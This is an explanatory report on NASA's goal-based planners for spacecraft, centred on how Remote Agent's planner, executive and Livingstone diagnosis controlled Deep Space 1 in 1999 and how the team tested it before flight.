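# NASA's Remote Agent and later goal-based planners for spacecraft and Mars rovers

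## Commanding a spacecraft by timed sequence or by goal

Goal-based planners are programs that turn goals for a spacecraft into activities and, ultimately, the commands to carry them out. NASA has used them on several missions since the late 1990s. Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. The Autonomous Sciencecraft ran on the Earth Observing One satellite, MAPGEN helped people on the ground plan daily activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and the On Board Planner has scheduled the rover Perseverance's daily activities since October 2023. All four differ from the older practice, in which engineers on Earth write the commands and specify when the spacecraft should execute them.

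### Why engineers write commands in advance

Distance is the first reason operators can't drive a Mars rover with a joystick. A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Spirit or Opportunity and back, according to *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009). By the time an operator saw a wheel begin to slip, the rover would already have dug itself in or moved on.

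Contact is also scarce. Sending data straight to Earth used so much of the two rovers' energy that they relayed it through orbiters, which passed overhead four times a sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes) for about fifteen minutes each. Two of those passes came at night, and using them drained the batteries, so the team rarely did. Probes farther from Earth go longer between contacts. Cassini, which left for Saturn in 1997, was to be in touch with Earth for eight hours once a week outside its busiest periods, according to *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues. Between contacts a probe may broadcast a weak signal, but there is no guarantee that anyone will receive it, so the probe generally can't get prompt help from the ground.

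One remedy would be to move the planning on board, but spacecraft processors are slow because they must be hardened against radiation, which corrupts and damages ordinary chips. Deep Space 1 carried a hardened processor called the RAD6000. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment*, the team's own validation report, that a plan with 15 to 25 executable activities took 50 to 90 minutes to generate using about a quarter of the processor. That was tolerable for a probe cruising between planets, which could generate the next plan while carrying out the current one, but far too slow for an emergency.

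### From mission plan to uplink

Operations teams therefore work with sequences, which are lists of commands that people prepare on the ground, usually with fixed times, for the spacecraft to carry out later. Pell and colleagues, who helped build Remote Agent, describe the conventional steps. Scientists and managers first settle on a mission plan, which divides scarce observing time among competing investigations. Engineers then turn the plan into a time-ordered list of commands. Some commands are as small as opening a valve or changing one parameter, while others, such as turning the main antenna towards Earth, start a longer routine in the flight software (the conventional onboard programs that control the hardware). The engineers often run the list on a testbed, a ground copy or simulation of the spacecraft, to predict its response, and they revise the list if they dislike the prediction.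 The Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas, then transmits the dozens or hundreds of commands in one load, a step called the uplink. On board, a simple program issues each command at its set time, and afterwards the team compares the telemetry, the measurements that the spacecraft transmits, with the prediction.

For Spirit and Opportunity, the same work had to fit into about ten hours. Barrett and colleagues describe the process after five years on Mars. Scientists picked observations, planners fitted them to the available energy and data storage, and specialists wrote the instrument sequences or took them from an archive of all those already run on Mars. Scripts merged the pieces, and a simulation checked the result for timing errors and violations of flight rules, the written limits on how operators may use the vehicle. The team fixed each violation or waived it, for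 instance when analysis showed that the rule did not apply in that case. People met at several points to inspect and approve the product before it went to the antenna. Barrett and colleagues call the process "intensely manual" and see this as both a weakness and a strength, because each low-level inspection gave people another chance to make or catch an error.

A major advantage of a timed sequence is that the people who approve it can read what the spacecraft will do and when. Any planner that replaces it has to offer them something comparable.

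### What a sequence leaves out

Suppose an engineer wants three pictures of an asteroid. With invented times, the sequence might run as follows:

- 10:00, turn the spacecraft to point the camera at the asteroid
- 10:10, switch the camera on
- 10:15, 10:20 and 10:25, take a picture
- 10:30, switch the camera off

Suppose the camera resets itself at 10:17 and stays off. At 10:20 the onboard program issues the next command on the list, and the camera does nothing. The list includes a command to switch the camera on at 10:10, but not the requirement that it still be on at 10:20, or the fact that it needs power to take pictures. The engineer knew both but sent up only the commands, so the onboard software cannot work out that switching the camera on again would save the remaining pictures. People on the ground discover the loss at the next contact, perhaps days later.

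Written as a goal, the same need specifies no commands, only the condition that the camera is on from 10:10 to 10:30. Bernard and colleagues use almost this example to explain Remote Agent, with a goal to keep a device on from one time to another. If the software finds the device off during that period, it issues whatever commands are necessary to turn it on again. It can make this repair because the goal gives it a condition to compare with the sensor readings throughout the interval.

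However, a goal includes only as much of the purpose as someone has written into it. A camera that is on but pointing at empty sky still satisfies the condition above. To cover the pictures as well, the engineer would have to state the goal one level higher ("take three pictures of this asteroid") and also describe what taking a picture requires: power to the camera, the right pointing, and a spacecraft that is not turning.

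In a 2008 conference paper, Daniel Dvorak, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), criticised command sequencing for leaving objectives, health constraints and dependencies in the planning process on the ground. He wrote that the sequence sent to the spacecraft omits this information, so the spacecraft cannot use it to monitor its status, allocate resources and handle faults. The paper's abstract appears in *Publications*, JPL's list of work from its Mission Data System project.

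Some sequences can respond to events better than the one in the asteroid example. Barrett and colleagues explain that drives on Mars were too uncertain for a plain list of commands, because nobody could know what lay beneath the dust, so engineers broke each drive into small steps with progress and safety checks between them and wrote branches for the likely outcomes. Cassini had more extensive automatic recovery for its most dangerous moment, the engine burn that would put it in orbit around Saturn. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup engine, restart the same sequence and recompute how much change in velocity the new burn still had to supply. Pell and colleagues point out that engineers designed that sequence and the software around it for one phase of one mission, and that Cassini still could not generate a new sequence itself. Someone has to foresee each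 such repair and write it in beforehand, which is why teams reserved this treatment for critical events.

For the rest of a mission, spacecraft rely on fault protection, onboard software that detects dangerous conditions and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. This software can sometimes diagnose and fix a failure and return the spacecraft to work, but often it can only abort the running sequence and enter a safe mode. In safe mode, minimal hardware keeps the spacecraft healthy for days or weeks until operators decide what to do, and the observations planned for that time do not take place.

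### Planner, executive and domain model

The systems in the later cases differ a good deal, but they draw on a common set of parts, the first of which is the goal. *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (Dvorak, Gersh and colleagues, 2006), a set of slides for a working group that Dvorak chaired, defines a goal as an explicit expression of what the operator or customer intends. A goal specifies what should happen but leaves open how, takes a form that people or software can verify, and is sent to the spacecraft in the uplink. Dvorak and colleagues count flight rules as part of this intent, whereas Remote Agent's designers put such rules in the domain model.

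A domain model is a written description of the spacecraft's activities, states, resources and rules. The Deep Space 1 model had rules against taking pictures while the main engine was thrusting and against turning the spacecraft during a scheduled contact with the ground antennas. General-purpose reasoning software reads the model and works out what follows from it. The same software can be used on a new mission with a new model. In conventional flight software, the rules are mixed in with the control logic. Bernard and colleagues, who built the system, claim that separating the rules makes them substantially easier for mission engineers to understand and verify.

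The planner is the software that selects and schedules activities so that the plan meets the goals and respects the constraints. It starts from the goals for the coming period and the state the spacecraft will be in when that period begins. If a goal calls for a picture, the planner adds the picture-taking activity. In the model, that activity requires a period of steady pointing, so the planner adds the pointing too, and then a turn if the spacecraft is facing the wrong way. Each added activity may have requirements of its own. The computation this search requires typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, as Pell and colleagues note, so Remote Agent's designers had the planner work through a mission in stretches of hours or days.

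An executive carries out the plan. It breaks each activity into commands, issues them to the flight software, and checks what happened. To check, it needs an estimate of the spacecraft's state, which in Remote Agent came from a separate diagnostic component. When a step fails, the executive can try another method of achieving the same result. Activities in a Remote Agent plan had flexible start and end times, and this slack allowed a repair to delay later activities without invalidating the plan. If the slack ran out, or no method worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a stable standby state, and requested a new plan that started from the current situation.

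The planner does not have to run on the spacecraft. MAPGEN ran on Earth, and the Spirit and Opportunity team translated its output into ordinary command sequences before sending them to the rovers.

### Goals and activities

A planner can be given goals to achieve or activities to carry out, and writers on spacecraft autonomy do not always distinguish the two. "During the next week take pictures of the following asteroids" is a goal in the full sense, because the planner must work out which activities will produce the pictures. An activity is work that someone has already chosen, such as a camera observation with a known duration and known power and storage requirements. A planner that receives activities decides when they happen. It can move an activity, or drop it if energy runs short, but it cannot replace a failed observation with a different one that would serve the same purpose, because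 its input does not include the purpose.

In practice, the boundary between commanding by sequence and commanding by goal is gradual. Scientists supplied the activities that went into MAPGEN, but the planning process added work nobody had requested, such as periods of heating and times when the rover's computer had to be awake. Remote Agent could operate anywhere along the range. Bernard and colleagues list six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, operators send commands directly in real time. At the second, the executive runs a prepared sequence, and at the third it runs a whole plan made on the ground. At the fourth, the onboard planner confirms the ground-made plan. At the fifth, the ground leaves some goals for the planner to expand, and at the sixth it sends only goals. Operators chose the level by how much detail they specified, leaving the software to decide the rest. Pell and colleagues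 wanted this flexibility so that a cautious team could begin with very little autonomy, extend it as confidence grew, and take back full control for a risky manoeuvre.

If a planner can schedule activities that people have picked, that is good evidence that its models of time, power and rules work, but much weaker evidence that software can be trusted to choose the activities.

### Software that already acts without an operator

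One concern about commanding by goal is that nobody on the ground has approved the exact commands the spacecraft will execute. The Remote Agent team answered that this was already true of every spacecraft. Attitude control, the software that keeps a spacecraft pointed correctly, continually issues commands based on current readings, and fault protection does the same when something breaks. Bernard and colleagues held that Remote Agent's behaviour was "not qualitatively different". They argued that engineers could predict it within bounds and gain confidence in it by testing, as they did with the older software.

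The comparison with attitude control shows that operators do not personally authorise everything a spacecraft does. It is less convincing about whether they can predict what a planner will do. Attitude control involves a handful of measured quantities and a few thrusters or wheels, whereas a planner combines many activities, possibly in orders no one has seen before. Pell and colleagues admit that the higher the level at which the spacecraft initiates its activity, the harder it is for operators to predict its detailed state at a given moment and to send a command that does not interfere. Bernard and colleagues concede, later in the same report, that there was not yet a method for characterising Remote Agent's behaviour in novel situations.

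Robert Rasmussen, a JPL engineer, wrote in 2008, in another abstract on JPL's list, that fault protection for guidance and control had an enduring reputation as one of the more complex and troublesome parts of spacecraft design. The principles behind it were rarely visible in the systems that flew, which he blamed for poorly understood behaviour and loss of confidence. Fault protection, which the Remote Agent team cited as a precedent, had therefore won acceptance without being easy to understand. If explicit goals and models make onboard decisions easier to inspect, they could improve on both fault protection and the timed sequence.

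### The goal layer

Advocates of commanding by goal expected it to improve on timed sequences. Dvorak and colleagues say its benefits include goals that are easier to read and verify than sequences, more rigorous and complete checks on plans, and direct monitoring of results during execution. Their slides include no measurements to support these claims. Such measurements have to come from missions, and most of the published mission evidence comes from the teams that built the planners.

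The claims apply to what this report calls the goal layer, which consists of the stated goals, the domain model and the planner that reads them. A spacecraft under goal-based control also depends on execution, message passing between programs, state estimation and ground tools, but these are outside the goal layer.

One question for each mission is what the explicit goals and models contributed to verification and validation (checking that software meets its specification and does the job it was built for) and to the trust of the operators who had to let the software run. The other is what failed outside the goal layer, where a clear goal and a correct model offer no protection. Remote Agent had such a failure within a day or so of taking control of Deep Space 1. Its executive deadlocked, with concurrent processes each waiting for another, and stopped carrying out the plan while the ion engine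 was still on.

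## How Remote Agent turned goals into commands

Remote Agent consisted of four programs: the executive, the planner, a mission manager that kept the list of goals, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone that worked out the state of the hardware. Researchers and engineers at JPL and at NASA's Ames Research Center in California developed them between 1995 and 1999.

### From a simulated Saturn arrival to Deep Space 1

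In early 1995 NASA announced the New Millennium Program, a series of low-cost missions to test new technology. According to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998), JPL spacecraft engineers then challenged artificial intelligence researchers at the two centres to demonstrate a complete control system within five months. The test case was a simulated, scaled-down Cassini that had to enter orbit around Saturn even if any one part failed. *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype* (Pell, Bernard and colleagues, 1998) says the demonstration's success led to Remote Agent's selection for Deep Space 1, the programme's first flight.

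Remote Agent was originally meant to be part of the probe's main software, and its builders joined the flight software team in December 1995. In March 1997 the project rebuilt that software, basing it on the Mars Pathfinder lander's programs, and cut Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. Bernard and colleagues explain that the team then wrote models only for the subsystems and faults that the experiment needed. The modeled subsystems included the ion engine, attitude control, the camera and parts of the power and data systems. Conventional flight software kept control of everything else.

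Remote Agent's code was also separate from the flight software. The team wrote Remote Agent in Lisp, a programming language long used in artificial intelligence research, whereas the flight software was in C. A small C program, the Remote Agent Experiment Manager, relayed every message between the two. The manager was on board when Deep Space 1 launched in October 1998, and the team sent up the Lisp code later. A start message made the manager unpack that code into memory and run it. A stop message ended the experiment normally, and an abort message killed it. While Remote Agent was off, the manager discarded any message addressed to it, so the other programs did not have to track whether it was running.

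Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily take the spacecraft back. The older fault protection also remained active. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower so that it would respond to a fault first. If Remote Agent did not clear the fault quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

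The experiment could use up to 32 of the spacecraft's 128 megabytes of memory and up to 45 per cent of a 20-megahertz processor. Its memory use peaked at about 29 megabytes in ground tests.

### The two goals that flew

The mission manager held a file called the mission profile, which listed goals over an extended period. In principle, the profile could cover a whole mission with no further instructions from Earth. But Bernard and colleagues expected operators to edit it during the mission, for instance because the schedule for the ground antennas can change from week to week.

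For the flight, the profile contained two goals:

- carry out orbit determination for one hour every day
- run the ion engine for at most 12 hours

Orbit determination means working out where the spacecraft is and where it is heading. On Deep Space 1, a navigation program called AutoNav did this using pictures of "beacon" asteroids, whose known positions served as reference points. The ion engine used electricity from the solar panels to produce a weak thrust over long periods.

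Earlier versions of the experiment called for about four days of thrusting, but in March 1999 the project limited it to 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team adjusted the profile so that the planner would schedule less thrusting. With a conventional sequence, engineers would have had to rewrite the timed commands. The team still had to design and test a new scenario around the changed goal.

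When the executive requested a plan, the mission manager selected the goals for the next planning period, typically several days, and combined them with the state the executive expected the spacecraft to be in when that period began. Together, the goals and the expected state defined the problem the planner had to solve.

Muscettola and colleagues found that spacecraft work required kinds of goals that earlier planners did not handle. Daily orbit determination is a periodic goal, which the planner must expand into separate sessions. Thrusting is an accumulation goal, for which the planner chooses the intervals and keeps a running total across interruptions. Keeping the main antenna pointed at Earth is a default goal, which applies unless something else requires a different direction.

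### From orbit determination to pictures and turns

The planner expanded the orbit determination goal by following requirements in its domain model:

1. Orbit determination requires pictures of beacon asteroids.
2. The model does not list the asteroids. It directs the planner to query AutoNav, which returns its requests for observations.
3. Each observation requires the camera to take a series of pictures.
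4. While it takes them, the camera must be on and working, and the spacecraft must hold steady with the camera pointing at the asteroid.
5. If the spacecraft is facing another way, the planner adds a turn. It gets the length of the turn from the attitude control software, which also reports whether the turn is permitted. In this experiment, turns had to keep the solar panels facing the Sun.

The ground team therefore never had to specify a target, a camera command or a turn. Much of that detail came from AutoNav and the attitude control software, which the designers called planning experts. Other teams had already built these programs, so it made little sense to copy their navigation and attitude calculations into the planner's model. AutoNav also supplied the ion engine's planned thrust directions and levels, and the total thrusting time for the period. The two goals in the profile could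 be short because other onboard software supplied its own goals. As a result, someone checking a plan against the domain model alone could not tell whether the planner had received the right asteroids.

AutoNav could request more observations than fit in the available time. If the planner could not find a legal place for an observation, it rejected that one and continued with the rest.

### The rule for thrusting

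Engineers wrote the planner's rules in the Domain Description Language, which represents the spacecraft as a set of timelines. Each timeline is the history of one state variable, such as where the spacecraft is pointing or what the ion engine is doing. It consists of tokens, each a value or activity that holds over an interval, for example "engine in standby" or "turning from Earth to the asteroid".

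The rules, called compatibilities, state which other tokens must accompany a given token and how their times must relate. Bernard and colleagues print the one for a period of thrusting. It has four conditions:

| Relation in the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| met by | The engine is in standby immediately before thrusting |
| meets | The engine is in standby immediately afterwards |
| contained by | The spacecraft points steadily along the thrust direction for the whole period |
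| equal | Power use rises by 2,416 watts for exactly the same interval |

Each condition can trigger further rules. Steady pointing has its own compatibility, which requires a permitted turn before it and another after it. An engineer can therefore trace a turn before the engine starts to the pointing rule, and from there to the engine's rule requiring steady pointing. The power condition adds to a running total, which the planner must keep below the operations team's prediction of solar panel output.

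The published rule seems slightly simplified. Bernard and colleagues also list separate tokens for starting up and shutting down the engine, which would fall between standby and thrusting.

The table below shows part of a plan that obeys the rules, with illustrative times. For simplicity, the plan includes only one asteroid and leaves out startup and shutdown. In the flight experiment, the spacecraft faced the same direction for thrusting as for pointing its main antenna at Earth.

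| Timeline | 09:00–09:15 | 09:15–09:45 | 09:45–10:00 | 10:00–10:10 | 10:10–16:10 | 16:10–16:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Turning to asteroid | Steady on asteroid | Turning to Earth | Steady on Earth | Steady on Earth | Steady on Earth |
| Camera | Idle | Taking pictures | Idle | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Ion engine | Standby | Standby | Standby | Standby | Thrusting | Standby |
| Added power | None | 140 watts | None | None | 2,416 watts | None |

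The 140-watt figure for the camera comes from a picture-taking rule that Muscettola and colleagues published before the flight. The same rule requires the camera to be idle immediately before and after each picture-taking activity. A rule also forbids taking pictures during thrusting, so the engine stays in standby until the spacecraft has finished with the asteroid.

Classical planning programs distinguish actions, which change the world at an instant, from states, which persist until something changes them. The Remote Agent team dropped this distinction because it did not fit the spacecraft. For example, the thrusters may fire more often to hold the spacecraft in a precise direction, which looks like a state, than to turn it, which looks like an action but may require firing only at the beginning and the end. Since turning and pointing both last for some time and use resources, the planner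 represents both as tokens and can apply the same kinds of rule to each.

The times in a real plan were ranges. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the turn may begin between 09:00 and 09:10 and takes 15 to 20 minutes. Steady pointing can begin between 09:15 and 09:30. If the turn begins at 09:06, that range narrows to between 09:21 and 09:26, and every later time that depends on it narrows as well. The executive made these updates during the flight. The time they took limited how quickly the executive could respond, so the planner simplified each finished plan to leave it as little calculation as possible.

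### Searching for a plan that fits

The planner began with an incomplete plan that contained only the starting state and the goals. It then looked for flaws, such as a goal with no place on a timeline or a rule the plan did not yet satisfy. It chose a flaw, repaired it by adding a token or a constraint, recalculated the permitted ranges for every affected time and value, and looked for the next flaw. When no flaws remained, the plan was ready for the executive.

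Sometimes a repair makes another goal impossible. Suppose the planner schedules a six-hour thrust at 09:00, then finds that the asteroid pictures must be taken between 09:00 and 10:00. The spacecraft is not allowed to take pictures while thrusting, so the two activities conflict. The planner then backtracks, undoing an earlier choice and trying an alternative, such as starting the engine after 10:00.

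Remote Agent's planner always undid the most recent choice first, whether or not that choice had caused the conflict. This method is simple, but it can waste a lot of time if the mistake came much earlier. The team therefore added heuristics, rules that decided which flaw the planner repaired first by giving each one a numerical priority. The heuristics affected whether the planner found a plan in the time available, but not whether the plan was legal. A mission that reused the planner would need new heuristics as well as a new domain model.

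Muscettola and colleagues wanted to keep the rules separate from the search so that spacecraft engineers could check the rules without understanding the search. This helps with verification, but only to a limited extent. An engineer can read the rule for thrusting and confirm that it is correct, but that does not show that the planner will produce a plan by the time the spacecraft needs it.

According to a 1998 account, the planner could generate plans of up to 156 tokens with 186 time constraints between them. The search took 649 steps; about 64 per cent were on the path to the finished plan, and the planner had to abandon the rest. The token count includes states and internal bookkeeping as well as activities, so it is much larger than the 15 to 25 executable activities in a plan made on the flight processor.

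Remote Agent's planner worked from individual rules, which was a controversial choice. Most practical planning systems of the time used recipes that people had written in advance for each kind of task, and some researchers doubted that a planner working from individual rules could ever be efficient. The Remote Agent team argued that Deep Space 1 had so many kinds of goal and operating mode that it would have needed too many recipes. Recipes also tend to mix facts about the spacecraft with advice on how to search for a plan.

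The model that flew was fairly small. The counts that Bernard and colleagues give for each subsystem add up to 18 timelines and 48 compatibilities. Its success is good evidence that planning from individual rules can work for a real spacecraft problem of that size. Modeling every subsystem over a whole mission would have been a much harder test.

### How the executive carried out a plan

The activities in the plan were still fairly abstract. For "take navigation pictures", the executive had to command a series of exposures and check that the camera stayed on throughout. Its instructions for breaking down each activity were written in a programming language called the Execution Support Language (ESL).

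An ESL procedure can contain several methods for reaching the same result and choose between them according to the state of the spacecraft. The published procedure for thrusting has three cases:

- If the engine is in standby, make sure that a particular power switch is on, set the thrust level and wait for confirmation. Then command attitude control to change to the mode it uses while the engine is thrusting.
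- If the engine is already thrusting, change only the thrust level.
- In any other state, report failure.

The planner's model did not include the change of attitude control mode. Nobody could predict exactly how long the engine would take to start, so a planner working hours ahead could not have scheduled the change precisely. The executive could make the change as soon as the engine's thrust level was confirmed. The designers generally tried to leave such details to the executive and had the planner reserve enough time and power for whatever the executive might have to do.

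They handled the amount of thrust in a similar way. The planner could plan more periods of thrust than the spacecraft would need. The executive tracked the accumulated thrust and, once there was enough, skipped the remaining periods and the turns that went with them. Another activity set a timer and stopped the engine after the permitted time.

*Remote Agent Demonstration*, by Dorais, Kurien and Rajan, defines the executive's goals as states it must maintain for a specified length of time. The executive maintained these states with property locks. When a task turned on a switch it needed, it also locked the property "this switch is on" in a database of the spacecraft's state. If Livingstone later inferred that the switch was off, the database entry changed and the executive detected that the lock no longer held. The executive then interrupted every task that depended on the switch and tried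 to turn the switch back on.

A lock therefore kept the purpose of a command available for as long as a task needed it.

Many such tasks ran at once, each in its own thread, an independent line of execution within the program. The executive made some tasks wait until a resource was free, and suspended or stopped others when a device failed. Running tasks this way gave the executive much of its flexibility but also made the program's behaviour depend on the exact order in which the threads ran. The deadlock in flight occurred between two of these threads.

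### How Livingstone diagnosed a fault

A spacecraft has too few sensors to measure the state of every part directly, and the sensors can fail, so Livingstone had to infer the state of the hardware from incomplete and sometimes false readings. It received a copy of each command the executive issued, along with sensor readings that other software had reduced to simple categories. A current of 0.3 amperes, for example, became "not zero".

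Its model described 57 components of Deep Space 1, including 12 power switches, 12 sensors that reported the switches' positions, and 8 thrusters with their valves. Each component had a list of possible modes. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model included the effects of each mode, such as no flow through a closed valve. It also described how commands and failures changed a component's mode, with a probability for each failure.

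After each command, Livingstone predicted the new modes and compared the readings they implied with the actual ones. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes consistent with all the actual readings.

Suppose the executive sends a command to switch off the camera, but the switch sensor still shows "on" and a current sensor still detects current. The switch may be stuck on, or it may have worked and both sensors are wrong. If, for illustration, each part has a one in a thousand chance of failing and the failures are independent, the first explanation has a probability of about one in a thousand and the second about one in a million, so Livingstone would report a stuck switch. If the switch sensor showed "on" but the current had fallen to zero, a faulty switch sensor would be the better explanation.

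With 57 components, there are too many combinations of modes to check one by one. When Livingstone found that a few modes could not all be true given the readings, it ruled out every larger combination that contained them. It also kept earlier conclusions that were still valid, so each combination required little new work.

Livingstone did not always need to identify which component had failed. One of the simulated faults prepared for the flight was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from the resulting pointing error that one of two valves had failed, but not which one. It could still recommend a change of attitude control mode that would work in either case.

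Most components also had an "unknown" mode, which was consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed even if no engineer had foreseen that failure. However, when a part was in this mode, the software had little information for finding a repair.

Critics had also argued that these simple models, which used terms such as "high", "low" and "not zero", were too general for practical use. Muscettola and colleagues replied that on Deep Space 1 the models were more than adequate, quick to write, and unlikely to need changing when engineers substituted a slightly different valve. Their evidence is limited to identifying what has failed and how to work around it. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that such a model cannot calculate how well the spacecraft would perform with a failed thruster.

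Bernard and colleagues also state that Livingstone's search methods are guaranteed to cover everything in the model. Muscettola and colleagues are more careful. They say that the fast form of logic they used can miss conclusions in general, but that it suited their models, which had few or no feedback loops. Either way, Livingstone could be no more reliable than its model of the hardware.

### Repairing a fault within the plan

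Remote Agent had two ways to recover from a fault. The first left the plan in place. Bernard and colleagues illustrate it with a camera that has to be on for navigation pictures:

1. The executive sends the command to switch on the camera.
2. Livingstone predicts readings that are consistent with the camera being on. The actual readings do not match, so it infers the most likely failure and reports it to the executive.
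3. The executive requests a repair.
4. Using the same model, Livingstone finds the cheapest state it can reach from the fault that would satisfy the request. It returns the first action, which may be as simple as sending the command again or resetting a device.
5. The executive carries out that action, and Livingstone checks the result and supplies another action if necessary.

Throughout this process the picture-taking activity is still in progress, and the slack in the plan absorbs the delay.

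Repairing one device could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the mechanisms that swivelled the ion engine and the solar panels shared one electronics board. Switching the board off and on could restore communication with the engine's mechanism but would also interrupt control of the panels. The executive's request to Livingstone therefore included the conditions that the repair had to preserve as well as the one it had to restore.

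### Going to standby and making a new plan

The second method was to go to standby and request a new plan. The executive did this if every repair failed or a deadline passed before one succeeded. The request listed any device that no longer worked, so that the new plan would meet the remaining goals as far as the damaged spacecraft allowed.

The team prepared a simulated fault to test this method. The executive would try to switch off the camera, and false readings would indicate that the switch was stuck on. After several failed attempts, Livingstone would treat the fault as permanent. The planner would then have to make a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

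The flight software treated standby as a normal condition, so standby did not trigger fault protection. But a new plan took most of an hour or longer to generate, and Muscettola and colleagues point out that a failure during a comet encounter could mean losing all of the science, because the comet would be out of sight before the plan was ready. They therefore put considerable effort into repairs that kept the existing plan.

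In normal operation, the spacecraft could plan without stopping. Each plan could include an activity for generating the next one. The planner generated the new plan while the executive continued with the current one, and the executive then moved directly to the new plan.

Both recovery methods depended on the executive, so they could handle a broken camera or a stuck valve but not an executive that had stopped working.

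### Three descriptions of the same engine

Each part of Remote Agent worked with its own kind of goal and its own description of the hardware. The ion engine appeared in all three:

| Component | Kind of goal | Description of the ion engine |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A result over a planning period, such as at most 12 hours of thrusting | Timelines and rules for thrust, pointing, power and accumulated time |
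| Executive | A state to maintain for a set time, such as a given thrust level | Procedures for starting, adjusting and stopping the engine |
| Livingstone | A hardware configuration to establish or restore | Seven modes, including normal thrusting, a hung controller and "unknown" |

This division kept each component's model small and made the reasoning faster, because each model could leave out whatever its component did not use. The planner's model did not need to include how an engine controller could hang, and Livingstone's did not need to include the thrust schedule.

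The drawback was that engineers had to describe the same engine three times and keep the descriptions consistent. For example, if the planner's model allowed too little time for starting the engine, the executive could follow its own procedure correctly and still miss a deadline in the plan.

It also limits Bernard and colleagues' claim that the whole system could command the spacecraft directly from engineers' knowledge of it, without a costly and error-prone translation into flight software. The claim fits the planner and Livingstone well, since both worked from declarative rules. The executive also used declarative descriptions of devices where it could, but Muscettola and colleagues say that its developers programmed it mainly through procedures. A reviewer could confirm from the planner's rules that the engine would be in standby before and after thrusting, but had to read the executive's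 code to confirm that attitude control would change mode at the right moment.

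## Testing Remote Agent and persuading the Deep Space 1 team

Before Remote Agent could control Deep Space 1, its builders had to convince the project that it would work and could not harm the spacecraft. There was no established method for testing such software for flight, so the team treated the method as one of the experiment's results. Before the flight, Smith, Millar and colleagues wrote in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that the testing strategy had to be credible and scale up to missions that made full use of autonomy.

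Remote Agent's builders had little time to persuade the flight team. When the project cut Remote Agent back to an experiment in 1997, it also told the builders to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum. Bernard and colleagues report that, apart from a software review in September 1998, the two teams had little contact between December 1997 and February 1999, three months before the experiment.

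### Testbeds from workstations to flight spares

Smith, Feather and Muscettola explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that a planner can fail by producing a plan that breaks the rules or by producing no plan within the time limit. They put the number of possible inputs in the billions. The most realistic testbed was a ground copy of the spacecraft built from flight spares, but many groups wanted to use such testbeds, which were hard to configure and ran no faster than real time. The team managed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them, the Hotbench.

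The team therefore spread its tests over six ground platforms:

| Platform | Equipment | Number | Processor speed relative to flight | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Ordinary computers and the team's own simulator | Unlimited | 35 times | August 1997 |
| Babybed | Faster non-flight processor and the team's simulator | 2 | 7 times | February 1998 |
| Radbed | Flight-type processor and the team's simulator | 1 | Same | April 1998 |
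| Papabed | Flight-type processor and the project's simulators | 1 | Same | November 1998 |
| Hotbench | Flight spares and the project's simulators | 1 | Same | March 1999 |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight spares and the project's simulators | 1 | Same | April 1999 |

The team's own simulator imitated little more than the messages from the flight software and the delays before they arrived. But it could skip idle periods, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour.

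Remote Agent communicated with the flight software through the same interfaces on every platform and could receive the same responses, which only became more realistic from one platform to the next. The team argued that many results from a cheap platform would therefore hold on an expensive one. It tested a wide range of faults on the Babybeds and the Radbed, and the most likely or most damaging ones on the Papabed. It used the Hotbench and the Deep Space 1 testbed to test normal operation and run a few checks on spacecraft safety. Four engineers working half-time spent six months on the tests. They ran more than 300 tests on the Babybeds for each of six software releases, but only two on the Deep Space 1 testbed.

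This argument is convincing for the planner, which took in a problem and returned a plan, and hardly depended on real-time events. It is weaker for the executive, which ran many concurrent threads. The deadlock in flight came from a timing error that had not appeared on any ground platform.

### Variations around a baseline

The tests started from the two scenarios the team then expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. Engineers varied the goals, the timing of faults and the flight software's responses.

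The testers described each test of the planner by 20 parameters, such as the start time, the camera's initial state, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of a turn. They picked a few values for each, largely by intuition. Testing every combination was impossible, so they generated 126 cases in which every permitted pair of values occurred at least once. For example, the camera could start in either of two states and a turn could have any of six lengths. All twelve combinations had to appear in the set, but not necessarily with every level of engine thrust.

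These cases differed from the baseline in many ways at once, which made failures hard to explain, so the team added 119 cases that each changed one value in a baseline known to produce a valid plan. If one of these failed, the engineers could check the changed value first. Bernard and colleagues count 269 planner tests, including some further tests of the interfaces, while Smith and colleagues count 289. The team repeated the tests for each of the six releases.

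One round of planner tests took 5.6 work-weeks, but running the cases and the automatic plan checkers accounted for only 0.1 of that. Engineers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, because some part of the planner's input changed with every release, sometimes without notice. Reviewing the results took another week and a half. When the planner ran out of time, it produced no plan to examine, so an engineer had to look for the cause in a record of the search.

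Tests of the whole system were also slow, because the team had no efficient way to create new scenarios. Each test had to run through the normal scenario up to the point of interest. To test a thruster failure during a turn, engineers had to wait at least six hours for the first turn.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this approach gave high confidence in goals close to the baseline and very little in others. They considered that a reasonable risk for a mission whose baseline changes slowly and is fixed well before use. But on Deep Space 1, the baseline changed two months before the flight.

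### Counting the errors

Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports:

| Component | Reports |
|---|---|
| Planner | 233 |
| Executive | 100 |
| Livingstone | 85 |
| System as a whole | 77 |
| Simulator | 30 |
| Remote Agent Experiment Manager | 22 |
| Communication | 22 |
| Other | 11 |

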